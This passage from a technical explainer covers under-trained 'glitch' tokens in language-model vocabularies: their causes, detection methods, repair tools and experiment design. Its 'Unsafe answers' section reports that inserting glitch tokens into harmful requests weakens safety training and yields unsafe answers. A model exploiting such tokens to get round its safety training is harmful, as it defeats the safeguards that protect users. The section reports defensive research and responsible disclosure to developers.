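| SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan | List of top posters in r/counting | Quality filter |
| BuyableInstoreAndOnline, quickShipAvailable | Code behind an online shop | Text extraction |
| PsyNetMessage, ForgeModLoader | Log files of video games | Quality filter |
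| Alternating "Ã" and "Â", in runs of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters | Wrongly decoded text | Quality filter or repair of the encoding |

The runs in the last row double in length because BPE kept merging two identical neighbors.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as "a possible, partial explanation", that OpenAI had built GPT-2's vocabulary from scraped web text but selected the models' training text more carefully. The general mechanism is now well established, but the details of this case are not. Land and Bartolo found "SolidGoldMagikarp" among the confirmed under-trained tokens of two later models, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not among those of GPT-2. The developers of both later models had reused GPT-2's vocabulary with other training text. OpenAI also reused the vocabulary for GPT-3. Reuse may therefore have mattered more than any cleaning step in GPT-2's own pipeline.

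The models may also have seen some of these names a few times. ChatGPT repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182", and a reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post suggested that the model treated the usernames as numbers because they appear among numbers in r/counting. A model that had never seen the name could not have learned that connection.

### GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and OLMo

Land and Bartolo's survey lets us compare how well different vocabularies fit the training text. For each model, they tested roughly the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1% chance when prompted to repeat it. Three of the models differ in a way that is useful for this comparison, and two of those share the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books, papers and code.

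| Model | Vocabulary built from | Model trained on | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | OpenAI's text for GPT-2 | The Pile | 200 of 999 tested |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | The Pile | The Pile | 10 of 993 tested |
| OLMo v1.7 (7 billion) | The Pile | Dolma, another open corpus | 178 of 993 tested |

The number of under-trained tokens most likely depends on how well the vocabulary matches the training text. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX trained on the same corpus, but GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, has 20 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary isn't necessarily worse, because OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's vocabulary with a different corpus and has almost as many under-trained tokens as GPT-J.

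Other models in the survey fit the pattern. Pythia, which shares its corpus and vocabulary with GPT-NeoX, has 14 confirmed under-trained tokens. Phi-2, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, has 103, while the largest version of GPT-2 has 67.

The three models also differ in size, architecture, length of training and treatment of weight decay. Size or length of training may matter a great deal, since Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B has 800, although they share a vocabulary. Weight decay could also explain part of the gap. The embeddings of missing tokens shrink to near zero in OLMo v1.7 but not in GPT-NeoX, where weight decay affects only the weights used in a given step. Land and Bartolo think the choice of weight decay probably affects how much harm under-trained tokens cause, but they know of no systematic test in recent models.

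Two smaller differences are less likely to matter. GPT-J's vocabulary includes 143 dummy tokens, added to round up its size. Land and Bartolo tested the same number of tokens in GPT-J as in GPT-2, which suggests they left the dummies out. OLMo's tokenizer had a fault that made more than 200 tokens for spaces and line breaks unreachable, meaning no text can produce them. The survey excluded unreachable tokens from the test.

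Land and Bartolo had counts of how often each token occurred during OLMo's first pass through its training data. The tokens that looked under-trained inside the model were the ones that had occurred least, which is the best evidence that the text caused the problem. Many of these tokens consist of unusual punctuation. One, "medscimonit", probably comes from the journal *Medical Science Monitor*, and the Pile contains a large collection of medical papers.

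A developer could get firmer evidence on how much the mismatch contributes by building one vocabulary from raw text and another from cleaned text, then training two otherwise identical models on the cleaned text. The difference in under-trained tokens would show the effect of building the vocabulary before cleaning the text.

### Under-trained tokens without a mismatch

A vocabulary can contain under-trained tokens even if the developer built it from the model's own training text. Land and Bartolo's examples from GPT-NeoX are all word fragments. "FFIRMED" is the end of "AFFIRMED", "affidav" is the start of "affidavit", and "taxp" is the start of "taxpayer". The tokenizer usually merges these fragments into longer tokens.

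BPE also counts all occurrences of a string equally, whether they come from a thousand documents or just one. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, published its tokenizer's training text, so Land and Bartolo could trace several under-trained tokens to individual files. One file repeats a run of placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another lists solutions to a word game by dialect, which gave the vocabulary a token for "Ostschwizertütsch", or eastern Swiss German. Document deduplication would not have prevented the first case, because the repetition is within a single file.

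*From Where Words Come* (2026) found a similar pattern across the vocabulary of a smaller StarCoder2 model, where variable names and parts of them account for 44% of under-trained tokens. The paper attributes such tokens to large code repositories, which repeat their own names so often that they have too much influence on the merges. Two other code models, CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, have larger vocabularies that cover more languages, and most of their under-trained tokens are words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

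An experiment in *MUTANT* (2025) suggests that the last merges are one source of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* compared two tokenizers of similar size for Indian languages, built from the same corpus and sharing the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one continued with ordinary BPE, while the other also merged neighboring words into short phrases. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary BPE tokenizer had far more tokens that looked under-trained than one trained with the other tokenizer. By the last 10% of the vocabulary, BPE has already merged the common strings, and the pieces of words that remain are rare. A short phrase made of common words may occur more often.

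Adding tokens to an existing vocabulary can also leave some of them under-trained. Developers add tokens to make a model more efficient in a new language, since longer tokens mean fewer of them per sentence. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compared two ways of adding 8,000 Estonian tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. When the tokens came from a separate Estonian tokenizer, more of them rarely occurred in new Estonian text than when they came from continuing BPE from the existing merges. This is probably because the old merges apply first and can split a word into pieces that never combine into the new token.

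### Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, called o200k, with GPT-4o in 2024. Many of its longer Chinese tokens are advertisements for gambling or pornography. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before BPE begins, so an English slogan cannot become one token. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge a whole slogan if enough spam pages repeat it.

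In *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts and students label these tokens. Many spam terms look innocent, so the panel relied partly on web searches. For example, one token means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. The labels also cover unofficial game servers, video sites and phrases the panel considered strange or useless.

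The published paper gives two figures for the share of such tokens. One table lists 773, or 46.6% of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters. The abstract gives "more than 23%", which matches an appendix count that also includes two-character tokens (912 of 3,920, or 23.3%). The abstract describes its figure as covering only pornography and gambling in tokens of more than two characters, but this appears to be a mistake. In the appendix, those two categories account for 799 tokens, or 20.4%.

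Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to explain and repeat the spam tokens and normal Chinese tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, judged the explanations, and a repetition counted as correct only if it matched the token exactly. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the models. GPT-4-turbo is the only one that uses an older vocabulary, which has no such spam tokens.

| Model | Explained, normal | Explained, spam | Repeated, normal | Repeated, spam |
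|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4-turbo's tokenizer splits the same spam phrases into shorter, more common tokens, and the model repeated all of them. It still scored 14 percentage points lower at explaining them than at explaining normal phrases, so some of GPT-4o's 44-point gap probably comes from the obscurity of the phrases. The repetition test is stronger evidence of a token problem because a model can repeat a phrase without knowing what it means.

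The models differ in more than their vocabularies, and a newer model might refuse to repeat pornographic terms. But GPT-4o also failed on a harmless phrase meaning "leave something for the host", so refusals can't explain every failure.

The problem continued in later models that use the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss models still used it in August 2025, and the documentation of *tiktoken-rs*, an independent software library, also lists it for GPT-5. It is unclear whether OpenAI's newest models, the GPT-6 series, also use it. The August 2026 release of OpenAI's own tokenizer library, *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), still uses o200k as the example, but this shows only that the library supports it.

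### Cleaned too late, or seen only in pretraining

One explanation for GPT-4o's failures is the same mismatch as in the earlier cases. OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from raw web text and then removed most of the spam before pretraining. Developers routinely filter out spam and pornography during preprocessing, and a vocabulary built after that filtering would be unlikely to contain hundreds of gambling advertisements.

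Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the spam remained in the pretraining text but was absent from post-training. The model would then have learned which spam phrases occur together, but not how to explain or repeat them on request. They observed that GPT models often respond to one spam token by producing others. A model that had never seen the tokens would not have learned to connect them. They also found a Chinese news page in mC4 with ordinary text in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, including the name of one lottery game 67 times. Filters that evaluate whole pages could easily keep such a page. But this is a single page from Google's corpus, so it can't establish what OpenAI's filters kept.

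The gpt-oss models allow a partial check because anyone can examine their embeddings. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* identifies about 936 tokens with embeddings so small that the tokens probably never appeared in training. These are reserved tokens and unusual bytes, not Chinese advertisements, which suggests that the advertisement tokens appeared at least occasionally in gpt-oss's training text. However, OpenAI may have used different text for GPT-4o a year earlier.

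In the same analysis, GPT-5 output the Malayalam word for "people" when prompted to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". The meanings are too close for the token's embedding to be mere noise, which suggests that a glitch token can carry some learned meaning. A model's failure to repeat a token therefore doesn't prove that the token was missing from its training data.

Both explanations can be partly right. OpenAI could have removed most of the spam after building the vocabulary, leaving enough for the model to learn that the phrases belong together, and then used no spam in post-training. To tell which matters more, researchers could test a model with this vocabulary before and after post-training. If it could repeat the spam tokens after pretraining but not later, the main cause would be the lack of examples in post-training. If it failed at both stages, the more likely cause would be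 too few examples in pretraining. OpenAI released gpt-oss only in its post-trained form, so outsiders cannot run this test.

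## Finding and repairing under-trained tokens

Anyone who can download a model can search it for under-trained tokens, even if its training text is secret. Land and Bartolo's survey procedure needs only the tokenizer and the model's parameters. It sets aside the vocabulary entries that no text can produce, ranks the others by how untrained their embeddings look, and tests the most suspicious ones with prompts.

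### Checking the vocabulary

The program first converts every token number back into text and encodes that text again. If this produces a different number, the token is unreachable. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) applied the same check to a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Of its 32,000 tokens, 224 were unreachable, 3 were control markers, and 2 could not be converted into text. Llama 2 has a token for every byte as well as tokens for ordinary characters, so it never uses the byte token for a plain letter.

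Tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes can't go through this check, so Land and Bartolo list them separately and leave them out of the prompt tests.

Unreachable tokens often indicate a configuration error. Cohere added more than 1,400 emoji tokens to Command R's vocabulary by hand, but the tokenizer never produced them, and their embeddings show no sign of training. The Gemma and Yi vocabularies had tokens for HTML tags, but their tokenizers split the tags up before they could match them to those tokens. The Gemma team released a correction after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

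### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

Most of the models in the survey have two embedding tables, an input table for reading tokens and an output table for predicting them. In these models, the input embedding of a token that never occurs in training stays small or shrinks toward zero. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the length, or norm, of their input embeddings and treat those with the shortest embeddings as the most likely to be under-trained.

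GPT-2, Command R and the Gemma models in the survey have tied embeddings, which means that a single table serves both purposes. Training then changes even the embeddings of tokens that never occur, so the norm is no longer a reliable sign. But it pushes all the unseen tokens in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of *n* tokens they know to be unused, then measure how far each token's embedding points away from that average:

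*u* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

distance of token *i* = 1 − (*E*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*E*ᵢ‖ × ‖*u*‖)

Here *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the embeddings of the unused tokens and *E*ᵢ is the embedding of the token under test. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results, and the double bars mean the norm. This measure, called cosine distance, depends only on direction, and a small distance suggests that the token is under-trained. If *u* is (2, 2), a token at (3, 3) has a distance of 0 and a token at (3, −3) has a distance of 1.

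A person has to supply the unused tokens. Many vocabularies contain reserved placeholders that work well, and the byte values F5 to FF are also convenient because they never occur in UTF-8 text. *MUTANT* reports creating its own reference by adding dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training.

Weight decay determines how clearly the norm separates unseen tokens from the rest. Ranking tokens by norm works even in GPT-NeoX, where the norms of unseen tokens are low but not near zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to rank its tokens by their output embeddings instead.

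Newer research supports using the norm to find tokens that a model has never seen. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the 256 single-byte tokens in four current open models. Thirteen byte values can't occur in valid UTF-8. In all four models, exactly those 13 tokens still had their starting norms, and the other bytes above the basic Latin range had clearly been trained. In Qwen3.8-27B, rows that no text can reach had a median norm of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

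The norm is less useful for estimating how rare a token was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that it rises with frequency only up to a point, which differs between models. For Qwen3.8-27B, their frequency estimates from norms came within a factor of four of estimates from public text. The estimates were much closer for another model, but in the remaining two the norm stopped rising at too low a frequency for the method to work well.

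A short embedding doesn't always belong to a rare token, either. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found that the shortest embeddings in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro belong to frequent tokens. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so Land and Bartolo's procedure would not use the norm there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more serious exception because its embeddings appear to be untied. In two small Pythia models, Quemy also found that the shortest tenth of the embeddings had moved as far from their initial values during training as the others had. Embeddings can therefore supply candidates for under-trained tokens, but a developer still has to test how the model behaves on them.

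### Confirming the candidates

Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that would make almost any normal token easy to predict. One shows a device repeating the token, another shows an assistant that quotes a phrase before explaining it, and the third is a long run of the token itself. The 1% threshold applies to the highest probability the model gives the token across the three prompts.

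To find out how much the 2% limit misses, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo v1.7 and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens confirmed 175, about 92% of that total, with a fiftieth of the tests. (The survey's summary table lists 178 for this model, which matches a slightly different ranking method.) The rankings also correlated with OLMo's token counts across the whole range from rare to common, although this is a check on only one model.

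The limit probably excludes more under-trained tokens in models that have many of them. In Qwen1.5 32B, the prompts confirmed 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested, more than four fifths, so many more likely fall just beyond the limit.

The prompts can also misclassify individual tokens. Jamba, a model from AI21, gives its start-of-text marker a probability of about one in 100 million because it reads the marker at the start of every text but never has to produce it. The marker's embedding shows plenty of training. The prompts can also miss an under-trained token, because many repetitions can help a model copy a token that it would get wrong in an ordinary request.

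Other tools choose their candidates differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that glitch tokens cluster among the embeddings. Their tool tests samples from each cluster and searches further only where it finds failures, which took about 80% less time than testing every token. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) instead searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next, so its users don't need to know how the developer set up embeddings and weight decay.

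The embedding measurements don't work on models that run only on their developers' servers. To test these models, Land and Bartolo put suspicious strings in a list of passwords and asked the model to reformat the list without changing the passwords. Because OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, Land and Bartolo could take candidates from open models with the same vocabulary. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these candidates. For Claude 2, they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, because the shorter tokens are likely to be leftovers from merging. Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which has a different tokenizer.

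### Why the counts differ

Land and Bartolo usually confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested ten models and flagged between 11.9% and 19.5%. They ran three tests on every token, asking the model to repeat it, spell it out and count its characters, and flagged the token if the model failed any of them. The difference is easiest to see in two closely related models that share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens:

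| Test | Model | Tokens flagged | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in all three prompts, top 2% only | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% |
| Fails to repeat | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Fails to repeat or spell | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Fails to repeat, spell or count | Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Spelling and counting account for almost half of the tokens in the last row. A model has to learn a token's letters from other text, and it can fail to do so even for a word it understands well. Tang and colleagues respond that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures depend on the token and don't just reflect a general weakness at counting. But a token can be hard to count because it is long or oddly spelled, even if the model has seen it often.

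The repetition test alone still flagged about 20 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo's procedure. It requires an exact copy on the first attempt, so a model fails if it drops the space at the start of a token. Land and Bartolo mention this as a common error and vary the spacing in their prompts to allow for it. The three tests also cover tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo exclude.

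Many flagged tokens are too common to be under-trained. Li and colleagues ran the same kinds of tests on seven models, then counted the flagged tokens in three collections of ordinary instructions and conversations. On average, they made up 2% to 3.4% of all tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo's flagged tokens included "hierarchy", which the model had misspelled. GPT-4 failed on one token, an insult, because it refused to repeat it.

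The larger counts are still useful to a developer who wants to know how often a model will mangle a name or a piece of code, whatever the cause. But they are poor evidence about preprocessing. The stricter procedure is better for that, although it can never confirm more than 2% of a vocabulary as under-trained.

### Why deleting merge rules fails

One repair is to delete the last merge that builds the bad token, so that the tokenizer instead produces two pieces that the model may have learned better. Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, where "rastructure" is a glitch token. The tokenizer also builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", and "Infrastructure" had worked normally. Without the merge, it split into three tokens, and the model failed the tests on it.

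Across the vocabulary, deleting the last merge for every flagged token in Qwen3.8-27B repaired about 12,000 tokens but broke about 14,000 others, raising the share of failing tokens from 11.9% to 12.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Deleting earlier merges as well broke even more normal tokens. It repaired more flagged tokens in one model but fewer in the other, so no single deletion depth worked best for both.

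### Repairs inside the model

Most repair methods change the model's internal activity after it receives a glitch token. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects activity that differs from the pattern for normal tokens. Its developers report that this repairs about half of the glitch tokens.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlitchEdit, which repairs a glitch token by editing its embedding, without further training. It blends the token's embedding with those of up to ten nearby normal tokens and keeps the original if no blend passes a test. A model that has learned almost nothing about a rare username might then treat it like some other name. The edit doesn't slow the model down, but if the input and output embeddings are tied, it also changes how the model predicts the token.

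Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner method adds small trainable parts called adapters to some of the model's later layers. The team trains them on prompts that contain glitch tokens, paired with the right answers. The adapters have less than 0.1% as many parameters as the model and switch on only when a prompt contains a listed token, so other requests go through the original model. In the team's tests, generation slowed from 66 to 63 tokens per second.

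Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.9% on five older models and 95.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. Tang and colleagues measured only 68.1% for the same method on Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between their tests. Fan and colleagues trained the adapters with the same repetition prompt they used to identify glitch tokens, and the 95.1% appears to refer to repetition alone. Tang and colleagues counted a token as repaired only if the model could repeat it, spell it and count its characters.

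### Replacing the token before the model sees it

After the tokenizer has encoded a request, GlitchPatch uses a short program to replace each glitch token on a prepared list with a series of normal tokens that spells the same text. The model and the tokenizer's merge rules stay unchanged. The program replaces the token for "rastructure" when it appears by itself, but "Infrastructure" keeps its usual token. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. When the words were separated by a space, it correctly described a library of icons. Replacing the single token also produced the relevant answer, without changing what the user had typed.

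To prepare the list, the program finds the ways of building a glitch token's text from normal tokens anywhere in the vocabulary, including combinations that BPE would never produce. It ranks these candidates with a quick estimate of how often their parts cause failures, then tests the best eight in full. Each candidate has to pass three basic tests, and the program scores it on 12 further prompts. With the default settings, the score is

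*U* = *F* / 12 − 2*R* / *P* − 0.02*A* / 8

where *P* is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token, *F* is the number of failures that the replacement fixes, *R* is the number of earlier passes that it breaks, and *A* is the number of tokens it adds.

Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. A replacement that adds two tokens, fixes seven failures and breaks one pass earns 0.58 for the fixes, then loses 0.50 for the broken pass and 0.005 for the added tokens, which leaves about 0.08. A replacement that adds two tokens, fixes five failures and breaks nothing scores about 0.41, so the program ranks it higher. The program accepts the best candidate only if it scores above 0.05 and the model then passes four new prompts with it. Otherwise, the program keeps the original token.

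Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on the same ten models:

| Method | What it changes | Flagged tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken, all models | Preparation time | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal activity | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Added adapters | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
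| GlitchPatch | Token sequence | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest repair rate on every model. It broke no normal tokens because it replaces only the tokens on its list. Its repair rate of 85.1% depends on choosing a separate replacement for each token. When the researchers instead split every glitch token into characters or bytes, they repaired at most 54%.

The comparison may favor GlitchPatch somewhat, because its developers ran the test and GlitchPatch selects replacements by the same three skills that the test measures, although with different wording. The developers also tried more realistic tasks on five of the models, such as answering questions about a named product, copying a sentence and completing code. Average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens was 45.2% before repair, 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and 67.8% with GlitchPatch. GlitchPatch's advantage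 was smaller on these tasks but still clear. The developers did not report results for similar inputs with normal tokens, which would show how much of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

The repair makes no difference to most requests. Across four standard benchmarks, only 1.5% of the questions contained a token that GlitchPatch replaced, and the replacement corrected five answers and spoiled two. The repair also can't help with a token that has no alternative spelling in the vocabulary, as was the case for 5% of the flagged tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. The best replacement depends on the model, so a developer has to prepare a new list after any further training.

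### Unsafe answers

Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's safety training. Land and Bartolo suggest that these tokens move the model away from the kinds of text it was trained on. The GlitchPatch team put a randomly chosen glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests for three models and had another model judge the answers. On average, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe before repair. GlitchPatch lowered the rate to 6.1%, and GlitchEdit lowered it to 8.8%.

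The team did not report a rate for the same requests without the glitch tokens, so the experiment can't show how much adding one raises the risk. It is good evidence that the encoding matters, because the text of each request was the same before and after the repair. The team could also have split some normal tokens in the same way as a control, in case any unusual division of the text changes how a model responds. Most of the tested tokens were not under-trained by Land and Bartolo's standard, so the result can't be attributed to a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text.

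The earlier GlitchEdit study reports a much larger effect, with the average rate of unsafe answers falling from 96.4% to 2.9% after repair. The starting rate was much higher, probably because the researchers used more effective tokens or requests than a random sample would provide. They found that some tokens caused unsafe answers across different model families, and reported their findings to nine developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

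### Preventing the problem

Repairing a finished model does not free the vocabulary slots that under-trained tokens occupy. Those slots could have gone to common strings, so that texts would take fewer tokens and less compute to process. To prevent the problem, the developer has to check for such tokens before the main training run, while they can still change the vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo recommend preprocessing text identically at every stage and building the vocabulary from a sample representative of the training text, which means drawing it after filtering and deduplication. They also advise particular care with control markers that appear as ordinary text, for instance in programming guides about language models. Several models had apparently trained on markers that should never have occurred in their data.

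The next check is to decode and re-encode each token in the finished vocabulary, especially after adding tokens by hand. For StableLM2, Stability AI reused an OpenAI vocabulary but changed the tokenizer to split numbers into single digits. This should have made the old tokens for longer numbers unreachable, but Land and Bartolo found that they were untrained and still reachable, which revealed a configuration error in one version of the tokenizer. A user of that version could have given the model tokens it had never learned.

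A small test run can then expose errors that the vocabulary check misses. The developer trains a small model on a sample of the real training text and applies the embedding and prompt tests to that model. Under-trained tokens that have something in common, such as carriage returns or one website's page code, suggest which step to inspect. Encoding the sample and counting each token takes even less compute, but it won't reveal an error that occurs later, when the training program loads the text.

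Other measures change how BPE chooses or uses its tokens. Land and Bartolo propose limiting how much a single document can contribute to the count of a pair, so that one odd file can't create a token. *From Where Words Come* extends this idea to large code repositories and argues that it would also remove many leftover fragments. BPE-dropout leaves the vocabulary unchanged but randomly skips some merges during training. "TheNitrome" and "Fan" then sometimes appear separately, so the fragment gets some training. Land and Bartolo know of no direct comparison on leading models that shows how well this works.

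## Working out which step caused a behavior

Suppose a model often misunderstands messages written in an informal dialect, and someone suspects that a quality filter removed most of that dialect from the pretraining text. How well they can test this depends on what they have access to. The developer can change the filter and train again. Someone with only the corpus can search it for the dialect. Someone with only the finished model has to infer what the training text contained from the model's embeddings, vocabulary or answers.

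### Designing a paired run

In a paired run, the developer trains one group of models on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, with the same number of tokens for each. Because the filter removes text, the developer needs a starting pool large enough that the filtered group doesn't see its pages more often than the unfiltered group does. Otherwise, the experiment will also measure the effect of repetition. Both groups should use the same tokenizer, since a vocabulary built from filtered text could also affect the results. If the problem appeared in a finished assistant, both groups also need identical post-training.

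Kim and colleagues used this design to study the effect of selecting text that resembles benchmark questions. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens each, drawn from the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a corpus or from all of it. They repeated each setting with three seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. On text from DCLM, accuracy on the targeted benchmarks rose with every step toward stricter selection, a pattern that is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two settings. Accuracy on other benchmarks showed no trend, which suggests that the models had not simply improved at everything. In a separate test, the team trained smaller models on five random samples from each of three corpora, and scores within a corpus differed little.

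The number of seeds determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose there are three runs per group, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

√(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82 points

Six runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, so the difference has to exceed about 2.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs per group, about 0.9 points would be enough.

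The developer should choose the behavioral measure before training. In the dialect example, speakers could write the same requests in their dialect and in standard English, and the measure would be the gap in correct answers between the two versions. A developer who instead compares the groups on 20 unrelated measures has about a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if the filter has no effect. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an analysis of how well small training runs predict larger ones, guards against this with hypotheses and an error tolerance that were written down before anyone read the accuracy figures.

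### Why small runs can mislead

Paired runs usually use small models to save computation. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that a controlled small experiment can establish cause and effect, but only for models of that size. Finding out whether the result holds at a larger scale requires training larger models. Small runs can't reveal anything about a behavior that appears only above a certain size.

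Another way to save computation is to give an existing model extra training on the text in question. According to König and colleagues, this tends to overstate how much private data leaks. Researchers usually repeat the added text several times, whereas a model in pretraining often sees a document once, early on, and then forgets much of it.

Small runs can also err in the other direction. FineWeb's test runs, for example, contained too little repetition to reveal a memorization problem.

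*DataDecide* (2025) tested how well results from small models predict which corpus is best for larger ones. It trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, and measured how often the better of two corpora at a small size was also better at the largest size. For the same amount of computation, eight methods that extrapolate from several sizes did no better than ranking the corpora by their results at one small size.

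*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* reanalyzed these models. Model sizes that ordered more pairs of corpora correctly tended to lead to better choices, but even a high share of correct pairs never guaranteed that the chosen corpus would be within one point of the best. With 25 corpora, there are 300 pairs. If the small models rank the best corpus third and make no other mistakes, they get 298 pairs right, yet a developer who picks the top-ranked corpus could still lose several points.

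Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters, can reverse which dataset produces the better model. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version of it with stricter limits on repeated text. DCLM did better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Each result was an average over three seeds, so using several seeds does not prevent such reversals.

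Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation of what one training step does to the model's error on test text:

improvement ≈ *aη* − *bη*²

Here *η* is the learning rate, *a* measures how well the training text pushes the model toward predicting the test text, and *b* measures the loss from overshooting. In an invented example, one corpus has *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, and another has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The first corpus gives the larger improvement at a learning rate of 0.1 (0.26 against 0.19), but the second does at 0.5 (0.75 against 0.50).

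The team then ranked 23 corpora with small models and compared the ranking with one from larger models, which had up to 1 billion parameters and training settings tuned to each corpus. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. At much lower rates, it was above 0.92. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small test models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate.

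This is a good way to rank corpora by prediction error, but it may not suit a study of behavior, because a model trained at such a low learning rate learns little and might never show the behavior. A developer would do better to repeat the paired run at several ordinary learning rates and at least two model sizes, and to rely on a difference only if it has the same direction in all of them. Even then, these two projects provide evidence only for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

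### Experiments within a single run

A developer who can do only one training run can still include an experiment in it. König and colleagues describe studies that compare documents in the training text with similar ones left out. If the developer randomly chooses which documents to include, any consistent difference in how the model handles the two groups comes from training on the included documents.

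The cutoff of a vocabulary allows a similar comparison. The last strings to get their own tokens are about as common as the first ones left out, so comparing how the model handles them estimates the effect of having a token. Both designs are weakened by making the comparison within one model, because training on one document can change how the model handles another. They also can't test a choice that affects the whole corpus, such as the strictness of a filter.

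König and colleagues warn that release date can mislead in natural comparisons between existing models. Newer models need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, but developers have also increasingly chosen training text that resembles the benchmarks, so the improvement may not come from architecture alone.

### Tracing a string through the corpus

Someone who has the corpus but can't train a model can search for the text behind an odd token. Land and Bartolo did this for StarCoder2, a code model with several tokens that each come from a single file. One of them begins "ittrLoremipumdolorsitamet". It comes from a Java file that repeats a long run of placeholder Latin starting with "Lorem" and ending with "ittr", so the token spans the end of one repetition and the start of the next. A more ordinary file would be unlikely to produce such a token, and the misspelling "ipum" makes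 the search more precise. They also traced the token "BjKPZFq" to a file of data encoded as random-looking letters, and the Swiss German tokens to the Wordle list.

These explanations of how the strings entered the vocabulary are convincing. But Land and Bartolo searched the text used to build the tokenizer, so to explain why the model never learned the strings, an investigator would also have to count each token in the model's own training text. If the count is zero, copies of the text saved after each preprocessing step would show which step removed the file. If the file is still there at the end, a single document may have been too little to learn from.

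Some problems can be traced without searching any text. Land and Bartolo noticed that StarCoder2's vocabulary has no token for the byte F1, so the tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. Ordinary text doesn't contain the byte, but a damaged file might. If the model suddenly changed the subject partway through such a file, the tokenizer would be the first thing to check.

### Inferring training text from GPT-5's answers

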